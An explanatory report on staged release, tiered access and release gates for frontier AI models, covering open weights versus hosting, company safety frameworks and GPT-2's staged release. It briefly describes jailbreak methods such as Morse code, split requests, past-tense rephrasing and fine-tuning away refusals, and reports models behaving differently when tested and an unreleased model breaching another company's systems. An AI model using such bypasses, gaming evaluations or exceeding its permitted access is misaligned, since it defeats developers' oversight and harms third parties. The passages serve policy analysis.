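# Staged Release and Tiered Access for Frontier AI Models: How Release Gates Shape Developer Incentives

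## Releases, access levels and release standards

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The company that trains one has to decide who may use it, for what, and when. A general release makes the model available to any ordinary customer, through a product such as a chat application, through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests, or as a file to download. A limited release gives people outside the company narrower access, such as a trial with selected firms or a public version with some abilities switched off. Internal deployment means that the company's own staff use the model in their work, whether or not the company has released it.

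Academic AI researchers rarely used to consider whether or how to release a model. They wrote a paper and uploaded the trained model with it so that colleagues could check the results. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, describes how models were released as if they were scientific findings, although anyone who downloads a model can also use it as a tool. Many of the terms used to discuss release arose from unease with this practice.

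### Weights, hosting and what a developer can take back

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. With open weights, users get their own copy of the weights file. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests and receive answers.

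The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of sharing, three of which are kinds of hosting: a chat application only, an API, and an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own needs. The step from hosting to downloading differs in kind from the others, because every request to a hosted model passes through the host's machines. The host can therefore cut off a user, cap the number of requests, fix a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off, but can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Websites that distribute models can take a file down, which deters casual users, but people who have already saved it can keep running and sharing it.

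*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes two cases that show that a hosted model is easier to withdraw than leaked weights. Meta took down a public demo of its language model Galactica within three days of posting it, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and as a download later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release and the company could not recall them.

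Withdrawing a model ends future use, but users keep what it has already produced, and someone who has collected enough answers can train a second model to imitate it. Thieves might also steal the weights from the server. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, though they thought security at some companies might not hold against sophisticated attackers.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

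Safeguards are measures against misuse of a released model. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the model: classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), account monitoring, and bans. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several and hope that one catches what another misses.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as writing the request in Morse code, or splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions asked in separate conversations. One public exercise collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers train their models to resist known attacks, and many older ones now fail, but people keep finding new ones.

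The host of a model can notice and repair a jailbreak, but someone who has the weights may not need one, because they can leave out the external filters and train the refusals away. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Meta model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. They also cite researchers who stripped the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning interface. Hosting therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but it lets the provider detect such an attack and revoke access. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of published weights is weak evidence about the versions other people will make from them. That seems right, and it means that a developer who publishes weights should test the model both with and without its safeguards.

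### Grading access by time, user and function

A developer that wants to partially release a model can vary when people get access, who gets it, and what they can do with the model. The main release arrangements differ in which of these they vary.

| Arrangement | Time | Users | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no release decision | One decision | Any ordinary customer, or nobody outside | The whole model, or nothing |
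| Staged release | Several steps, with a decision between one and the next | Can widen at each step | Can widen at each step |
| Tiered access | Need not change | Differ from tier to tier | Can differ from tier to tier |

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, putting out larger versions over nine months. Developers often tier access by both user and function. For example, Google's image-recognition service could recognise the faces of a fixed set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use that feature. The functions available can also change over time. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested starting with research papers and a description of the architecture, then opening an API, and publishing the weights last.

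At any given time, a stage and a tier can look the same. If only fifty vetted firms have a model, an outsider cannot tell whether access will later widen or stay at that level. Stages and tiers differ in what the developer has committed to do next. An exit condition is a requirement, stated in advance, that ends a limited release by widening or withdrawing access. Without one, a stage can become a permanent tier even though nobody decided that it should.

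### The release gradient and structured access

Solaiman, writing at the AI company Hugging Face, looked at generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the release options on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to study and audit but give the developer less control over its risks. More closed releases concentrate power in the few companies rich enough to build such systems. She treats gating (admitting only selected people rather than the public) as a separate choice, since a developer can gate an API or, less reliably, a download.

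The gradient did much to replace the argument about "open or closed" with a question of degree. Staged release fits on it awkwardly because it is a way of moving between levels, while the other five are levels where a system can stay. It therefore helps to keep time separate from the other two lines. A later paper, *Beyond Release* (2025), points out that releasing a component does not mean people can use it, and adds resourcing, usability and utility as things to consider. For example, a very large model that anyone may download is of little use to someone without the hardware to run it.

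*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the control a developer keeps, and defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a system and its user. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent the user from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's handling of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Users reached the model through an interface, and OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords), those it banned (spam), and those it judged case by case (social media posts).

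Software is both a text that people can copy and a tool that does work. A developer who shares only the text will struggle to limit harm by withholding parts of it, because no amount of information enables only the good uses. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, since the output was sometimes offensive. Users either could not run it or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the full chatbot. Hosting avoids this dilemma by letting people use the tool without having the text.

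An obvious objection is that this puts the developer in charge of everyone else's access. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, and that publishing weights does not distribute power in the way people assume, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say in how others use it. The second point is sound, but it does not help a researcher whom the developer has turned away. The first depends on a government or independent body actually setting the terms.

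### Release gates

A release gate is a point at which someone uses a stated test to decide whether to allow wider access to a model. Describing a gate requires knowing who decides, what they test, and the consequences of passing or failing.

Toh and Jain compare three options for who decides whether a model can be released. Developers can judge their own models under rules they have published, which is fast, but nobody independent verifies the result. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which have more authority but are slow to set and coarse. The third option, which Toh and Jain recommend, is for an independent body to certify the model. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that no established mechanism existed for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so the company that gains from a release may also be the one that judges whether it should go ahead.

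A release test may combine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), red-teaming (attacking the model to find its weaknesses), and trials of dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks. These tests can miss a lot. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and researchers have bypassed safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

A developer that passes the release standard gains more customers and more income. If the only options are general release or no release, a developer that fails earns nothing from outside users until it fixes the model. A developer that already has a paid limited release loses only the extra income general release would have brought. The central dispute about limited release is whether this smaller loss weakens the developer's reason to fix the model.

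### Quality standards and safety standards

A release standard is the level of quality or safety that a model must reach to pass a gate. Quality and safety need separate treatment because a model that falls short on quality harms different people from one that falls short on safety.

A company whose coding model writes broken code will lose customers to rivals, so it has a reason to improve the model even without a release gate. But if a man uses an image model to make fake intimate pictures of a woman he knows, he is a satisfied user, and the woman he harmed was never a customer. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure because many harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Courts could make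 developers pay for some of the harm, but it remains uncertain how well existing liability law can do this.

Buyers notice some safety problems and miss some quality problems. A customer will notice if an AI agent deletes their files, and a public scandal can hurt sales. But Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed much the same. A user who enjoys being agreed with may never notice these errors. The distinction between quality and safety is clearest when comparing work that a buyer can check with misuse that hurts someone else.

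The incentive question is harder for safety than for quality. If a limited release weakens a developer's incentive to reach general release, complaints and cancelled contracts still give it reason to improve quality, but it may have little reason beyond the release gate to prevent misuse. Buyers can even weaken that incentive, since a strict filter also blocks legitimate requests and some customers will prefer a product with a looser one.

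How safe a model needs to be depends on who can use it. A model may be safe enough for fifty firms that the developer knows but not nearly safe enough for the public. If a developer spends little on safeguards during a small trial, it may be neglecting them, or it may be spending sensibly because the risk is small for now, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

### An example: a model that finds software flaws

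A model that is very good at finding flaws in software is dual use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. The maintainers of a widely used program can run it on their own code to find and repair weak points. An attacker can run it on the same code to find the same weak points, then break into computers whose owners have not yet installed the repairs. Shevlane adds that AI is dual use on a second level, because people can modify a system that its makers designed only for good purposes. For example, a developer might build a version that proposes repairs but refuses to write attack code. If its weights were open, an attacker could try to train it to stop refusing.

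AI agents have found software flaws that the makers did not know about, and Google's agent Big Sleep reportedly helped foil an attempt to exploit one in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is an open question whether such tools help defenders more than attackers overall.

Under the quality standard, the model should find real flaws and raise few false alarms, and maintainers will soon complain if it doesn't. The safety standard concerns how much the model helps an attacker, and the people who would suffer are the users of unrepaired software, most of whom have no dealings with the developer. Filters help less than one might hope, since attackers and defenders can both ask the model to "find the flaws in this code", so the developer has to consider who is asking. It could give the model to maintainers first and create a defensive window, a period in which defenders have a model that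 attackers do not. It could also offer suggested repairs to everyone but working attack code only to vetted security teams. An exit condition might then provide that general release follows once the maintainers of certain named programs have repaired the flaws the model found and outside testers have failed to break its safeguards, and that access ends if the model is found to have been used in an attack.

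## The single yes-or-no release decision

In a yes-or-no release decision, a developer either offers a model to every ordinary customer or keeps it inside the company. Anthropic once came close to adopting this as a rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) rested on a public commitment, first made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk below acceptable levels.

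There are four arguments for a yes-or-no release decision: outsiders can check it, it treats users alike, it gives the developer no partial reward for unfinished work, and it forces the developer to take responsibility for the result. Some of these arguments are stronger than others.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can find out whether a model is on general release by trying to buy access to it. A limited release is harder to monitor, because the developer may keep the list of users private and can add to it without telling anyone. If a company has promised to release a model to everyone or to nobody, finding even a small group of outside users with privileged access is enough to show that it has broken the promise.

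Outsiders can see whether a developer released a model, but not whether that decision was right. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI will not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning death or serious injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework defines severe harm fairly clearly, but not how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the standard "super vague" and points out that the same words would fit any level of danger. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the policy does not guarantee any practice for reducing risk.

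Someone outside the company has to see the model and the evidence to check the safety judgement behind a release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators in November 2026. One evaluator, Apollo Research, will examine selected models, including some that OpenAI has not released, for signs that they could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Evaluators with this access could check a limited release just as well as a general one. A two-option rule makes a release easier to observe, but it does little to help outsiders check the safety judgement, which is harder.

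### Equal treatment

With a general release, a student and a large bank can both get the model, and the developer does not choose which companies get a head start. With no release, no outside company gains an advantage over its competitors. If the developer selects fifty firms, a firm that was left out has a fair complaint, especially if it competes with one of the fifty.

Giving everyone permission to use a model does not give them equal access. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes that most people may lack the data, computing power and expertise to run even an open-source system. Withholding a model does not make access fully equal either, because the developer's own staff can still use it.

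Giving all users the same access treats them alike, but it may harm people who aren't users. If a model finds software flaws, for example, attackers with the same access as maintainers may use it to break into other people's computers. The equality argument works well against favouritism but is weaker against having an admission test. A developer can answer much of it by publishing the test and applying it to everyone who asks.

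### No reward for unfinished work

Under a yes-or-no rule, a developer cannot earn income from a limited release before its model meets the release standard. This removes a possible reason to delay the work needed to meet that standard.

A developer that stands to gain a large reward from passing a test can either improve the model or make the test easier. Making the test easier often takes less work, and the developer can usually do it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, but that the company's leadership makes the final decision. Withholding the reward until the work is finished is therefore most useful when someone other than the developer decides what counts as finished.

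### Owning the result

Under a two-option rule, a developer must either release a model to everyone and take responsibility for it, or withhold it. A developer that releases the model cannot easily excuse a failure by calling it an experiment. Labels such as "preview" and "trusted tester" may make that excuse easier, because they imply that users accepted some of the risk.

But responsibility does not depend only on how many people have the model. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. California later sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit's claims are allegations, but the case shows that a state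 can try to hold a developer responsible for what a model did before release.

General release can also make responsibility harder to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, notes that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway. Meta could not take the files back. Holding a developer responsible requires a way to make it pay for harm, and preferably a way for it to stop the harm, but a yes-or-no release decision provides neither.

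### Why two options may be too few

The main objection to a yes-or-no decision is that it rules out a third option that may be better than either releasing or withholding the model. The earlier example of a model that finds software flaws shows how. The numbers below are illustrative and use the same unit for benefits and harms.

Ordinary users would gain 100 from the model and defenders would gain 20. Expected harm, the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability, is 130 if everyone has access and 2 if only defenders do.

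| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 120 | 130 | -10 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited release to defenders | 20 | 2 | 18 |

A developer that can choose only between general release and no release should choose no release, since 0 is better than -10. But it then loses the 18 that a limited release would have produced. That would benefit only the attackers who exploit flaws that defenders failed to find.

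This depends on access staying limited. Suppose a leak gave attackers the model, caused the full harm of 130, and brought ordinary users no benefit. The result would be 20 minus 130, or -110. If such a leak were more than about 14% likely, withholding the model would be better than the limited release. A developer that uses this argument therefore needs to show that it can keep the model away from unauthorized users.

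A supporter of the two-option rule can also reply that the example holds the model fixed. If further work on safeguards cut the harm of general release from 130 to 30, general release would yield 120 minus 30, or 90, which is five times the limited release's 18. Comparing 18 with 0 today is of little use if one of the choices greatly delays the 90.

To see how much delay would matter, treat the figures as monthly and suppose that a developer that withholds the model takes 12 months to make it safe enough for everyone. Withholding yields nothing for 12 months and 90 a month after that. A limited release yields 18 a month while the work continues:

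- If the work still takes 12 months, the limited release comes out ahead by 216.
- If it takes 15 months, the two come out level. The limited release has produced 15 × 18 = 270, and the developer that withheld the model has had three months of general release, worth 3 × 90 = 270.
- If it takes longer than 15 months, withholding was better.

With these numbers, a limited release does more good than harm if it lengthens the work needed for general release by less than a quarter. It might also shorten that work, since the first users may find faults that the developer missed. The case for limited release therefore depends on whether it delays the improvements needed for general release, and by how much.

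The case for the two-option rule also depends on whether those improvements are possible. Better filters can stop plainly malicious requests but may do little about questions that attackers and maintainers both ask. If no amount of work could bring the harm down to 30, the choice would be between -10, 0 and 18, and the rule would give up the 18 for no later benefit.

### How far company frameworks are yes-or-no

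Many AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include protective measures for deployment, but only nine include conditions for halting it. This suggests that companies find it easier to promise to release a model carefully than to promise not to release it. The comparison predates the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks, which have both moved further from a simple yes-or-no decision.

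#### OpenAI

OpenAI's written rules are the closest of the three to a deploy-or-withhold threshold. The latest published edition, from April 2025, has two levels. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws, and Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

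At its High capability threshold, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards against misuse before external deployment. At Critical, the company says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. The table of thresholds applies the misuse requirement to external deployment in general, without distinguishing a trial with twenty firms from a public launch.

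In practice, a Critical rating has not stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity and that the company would release it with stronger safeguards. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it also rated Critical. Only a small group of vetted customers got it at first, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, and OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to every approved customer in its programme for advanced security work. OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. A strict choice between releasing the model to everyone and releasing it to nobody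 would have delayed this kind of benefit.

OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal. The company described stricter safeguards, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. The new rules may well be better, but a threshold is less useful to outsiders if the company can rewrite it just as it starts to constrain the company.

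#### Google DeepMind

Approval under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) looks like a yes-or-no decision. If a model reaches one of the framework's Critical Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could contribute to severe harm, an internal governance body must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before any external deployment. The developers must also provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough.

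However, the governance body judges the proposed deployment, including its size. Google DeepMind notes that small, private deployments may pose much less risk than large or public ones. The company may skip the usual capability assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the risk. The body could therefore approve a model for fifty users but refuse to release the same model to the public.

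The April 2026 edition also adds Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes this addition but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This limitation matters more when the risk assessment depends on how many firms get access, because an outsider can see that fifty firms have a model but cannot easily tell whether fifty was a sensible limit or just the number that made the risk look acceptable.

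#### Anthropic

Anthropic has moved furthest from the simple rule in its 2025 policy. The edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because Anthropic is unwilling to commit to following those recommendations if competitors do not.

The recommendations still begin with capability thresholds, one of which covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such a model, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic chose this wording because it cannot yet say in detail which tests or safeguards will be enough, and it admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.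 It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

Its own plan for these models provides for graded access. Classifiers screen dangerous requests, but trusted users can get exemptions. The company also publishes risk reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. This weighing is much closer to the calculation in the table above than to a fixed bar, and it has the same weakness, since the answer depends on numbers or judgements the developer supplies.

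All three companies still make yes-or-no decisions, but usually about a particular deployment, with particular users and safeguards. A company can refuse general release while approving a smaller one. Such frameworks may prevent a dangerous launch without creating the all-or-nothing pressure that supporters of the two-option rule want. Approving a small deployment does not by itself oblige the company to prepare the model for a larger one.

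### Publishing weights as a one-way step

The strongest argument for caution in approving a release applies to open weights. A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back weights it has already published.

A developer can act on what it learns after release if it hosts the model, but not if it has published the weights. As another illustration, suppose that general release would bring benefits of 120 a month, as before, but that the monthly harm is equally likely to be 30 or 230 and the developer does not know which. The expected harm is 130, so the expected net result in the first month is -10 whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights. Now suppose that the true level of harm becomes clear after a month. A host can keep the model running if the harm is 30 and shut it down if the harm is 230, for an expected net benefit of 45 a month from then on.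 A developer that has published the weights cannot withdraw them, so its expected net result remains -10 a month.

This picture of hosting is optimistic, since some harms happen too quickly to stop and others take years to notice. Still, it explains why a developer should require stronger evidence before publishing weights than before hosting the same model. Özcan and colleagues add that small, seemingly harmless changes during fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a published model's safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

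Company frameworks do not always treat the open release of model weights as the hardest step to approve. Google DeepMind normally recommends a level of security against theft for models that reach its thresholds, but it can accept a lower level if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Some exception is necessary, since protecting weights from theft makes little sense when anyone can download them, but this one leaves a great deal to a single judgement that the company cannot reverse.

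### What *Beyond the Binary* proposes

The title of *Beyond the Binary* refers to the choice between open and closed weights. This differs slightly from the choice between general release and no release, because a developer can put a model with closed weights on general release through an API. *Beyond the Binary* warns that a developer may treat openness as a goal in itself and publish the weights without enough evidence that this is safe.

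Özcan and colleagues found no common industry standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights, so one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. They cite a 2025 example in which Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on overall capability benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because those benchmarks did not measure the same risks as Anthropic's tests.

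They propose that openness should increase with demonstrated safety. Government AI safety institutes would develop risk thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Developers would then choose among several kinds of access:

- Most models could remain openly available, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones that a credible standard rated as low-risk.
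- For a frontier model that exceeds the safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights. The report compares this to biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which give trusted users access under security rules.
- Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment in which they run experiments on the model without getting the weights.
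- Some models might be too dangerous for any form of open access, even though this would leave most of the world without them.

The proposal also calls for research into safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded. Developers might train a model to resist tampering, encrypt parts of it so that only authorised users can modify them, or use "unlearning" to remove dangerous knowledge while keeping useful abilities. Özcan and colleagues describe these methods as promising but at an early stage. It would be a mistake to publish a dangerous model today on the assumption that one of them will work.

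The tiers are a clear improvement on asking only whether a model should be open or closed, but some leave the developer with less control than others. The provider hosts a sandbox and can close it if something goes wrong, whereas a verified download puts the weights on someone else's computer. If one of a hundred approved researchers leaks the file, removing that researcher from the list won't undo the leak. Before allowing even a few downloads, the developer should therefore consider whether it would accept the consequences of everyone having the model.

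## Staged release over time, from GPT-2 onward

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text for several paragraphs and mostly stay on topic. The company had trained four sizes of the model. It published the smallest right away and the other three over the next nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
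| February | 124 million | A paper and some of the code |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or mass-produce abusive posts. Larger models generally wrote more coherently, so staff wanted to learn from the small ones before deciding whether to release the large ones. The delay also gave other researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

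OpenAI's plan was less settled at first. In February it called its decision an experiment and promised only to discuss it again within six months, and it did not begin describing the process as a staged release until May. Shevlane, who interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for his study of GPT-2 and later cases, found that the decision was partly symbolic. A senior OpenAI employee told him that the company wanted to change publication habits before more dangerous models arrived. OpenAI was therefore practising caution as well as trying to find out whether GPT-2 was dangerous, and the practice could be useful even if the model turned out to be harmless.

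### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text they generated, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon tested them for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting their output.

In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of readers in one group in Cornell's early experiments judged generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the best generated samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, and it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post.

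Cornell's researchers then ran a study without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a news article about a seized North Korean ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people each rated a story on how believable, accurate and clear it was. Scores out of 10 averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

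OpenAI gave this small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. This reasoning compares each model only with the one before it, so a developer that divides a release into enough small steps can always say that the next one adds little, even if the steps add up to a lot. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the score of genuine news articles, would avoid this problem.

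Detecting machine-written text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Half the samples in its tests were machine-written, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Its simple detector from May was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model but 74% on text from the largest. By November, a better detector was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest model, but OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

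Detection accuracy of 95% is too low. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990 human posts.

In these tests, detectors trained on the largest model's text worked well on text from the smaller models, but detectors trained on the smaller models' text did worse on text from the larger ones. The early stages of the release were therefore a poor guide to how hard the last model's text would be to detect. OpenAI partly addressed this in May by publishing sample text from all four models, which let people study the larger models' writing without having access to the models.

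OpenAI staff looked for misuse on forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but this had declined by mid-May. They found no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit plans for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. Middlebury's researchers showed what a capable group could do by training GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. The model then produced text that mostly kept to each ideology. An existing detector recognised only a small share of this text as machine-written, although it almost never flagged human writing by mistake.

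### Criticism from other researchers

Many AI researchers disliked how OpenAI handled GPT-2. Some thought the company was exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and letting journalists try the model before most researchers could added to the suspicion. Shevlane explains why this suspicion is hard to avoid. Researchers get credit for creating a powerful new capability, which is also what creates a new risk, so a company can hardly warn about the risk without seeming to claim the credit.

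Others objected that they could not reproduce OpenAI's results or look for defences. OpenAI's partners had access under an agreement that required them to report every four weeks and submit papers for a safety review before publication, but most researchers had to wait for the public release. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that disinformation experts knew more than AI researchers about how people might use such a model to, for example, topple a government. That answers the objection well for misuse but less well for detection, a technical problem that more researchers could have helped with. In April 2019, a member of OpenAI's policy team had warned that the company was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

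One argument for giving everyone access is that publishing a model helps researchers find out whether people can misuse it. A doctoral student at Berkeley made this argument to Shevlane but admitted that by that point it is too late.

Restricting access also encouraged people to build their own versions. OpenAI had offered only limited access to researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built a similar model called Grover between April and late May. They trained it to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. They held back the largest version from the public at first, but sent it to researchers who emailed them.

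In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 using about $43,000 of free computing from Google, and would publish his version unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI staff talked to him about disinformation but did not persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, changed his mind by arguing that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that AI developers needed to get used to taking their time over models that might be dangerous. Leahy kept his model private, and it turned out to be much worse than the original.

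On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its third GPT-2 model, two graduate students at Brown University published one that was roughly as good as the largest GPT-2. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. Shevlane estimates that a malicious user had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the largest GPT-2, and he calls the staged release a partial success. Several companies cooperated. Hugging Face said it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did, and Nvidia kept the weights of its own much larger model private.

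OpenAI replied in August that coordination was "difficult, but possible". In November it explained that it had kept to its plan, even though others had released larger models, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. A senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision to publish. By then, withholding the largest GPT-2 would have protected very few people, so the last stage served mostly as practice.

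### From larger downloads to more users

Each stage of the GPT-2 release made a larger model permanently available to the public. OpenAI instead offered GPT-3 as a hosted service from June 2020, using a waiting list to control how quickly applicants got access. It dropped the list in November 2021 for developers in the countries it served. "Staged release" had first meant publishing larger and larger models, but could now also mean giving more and more people access to the same one.

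A developer can learn more about how people use a model by hosting it than by releasing its weights. OpenAI had to search public forums for misuse of GPT-2, but the host of a model can examine the requests themselves. Shevlane found that hosting GPT-3 also made it easier to bring in outside researchers. GPT-3 was also harder to copy than GPT-2 because it took far more computing power to train.

Hosting made the term "staged release" vaguer, because a host can widen access by admitting users, allowing more requests or adding features. It also changed the developer's incentives, because a host can charge its first customers. OpenAI gave GPT-2 away, so it had no income from the early stages that might have made it less eager to reach the last one. GPT-2 therefore provides little evidence about whether a paid limited release weakens a developer's reason to complete the later stages.

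### Is staging still worth the trouble?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety practices, doubts that staging adds much for hosted models. Most new models are only slightly more capable than those already available, so releasing one all at once rarely causes a large increase in available capabilities. He thinks staging is superfluous if a developer has tested its model thoroughly, left a margin for dangers the tests missed, made its safeguards hard to break and monitored use.

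The best reply is Stein-Perlman's own observation that no company seemed to be doing all of this very well. Staging is a backup, so companies that are worse at predicting and preventing misuse need it more. He also thought that models had not yet shown warning signs of dangerous capabilities when he wrote, and he expected staging to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical in cybersecurity suggests that this time may have come for at least one kind of misuse.

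A developer that is bad at testing and monitoring may also be bad at learning from a small release, because having fewer users helps only if someone looks at what they do. Staging therefore seems most useful to a developer whose tests have gaps but whose monitoring is good.

Stein-Perlman tentatively suggests that developers first release frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Alternatively, they could give more access to trusted users, or to a group of other users small enough for staff to monitor closely. A host can easily withhold fine-tuning. Scaffolding is harder to restrict because customers can write their own, although monitoring and limits on the number of requests can prevent some kinds.

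### What makes a stage informative

A stage is informative only if its result could change what the developer does next. The stage needs a question, a way to measure the answer, enough users to produce one, and a possible result that would stop the next stage.

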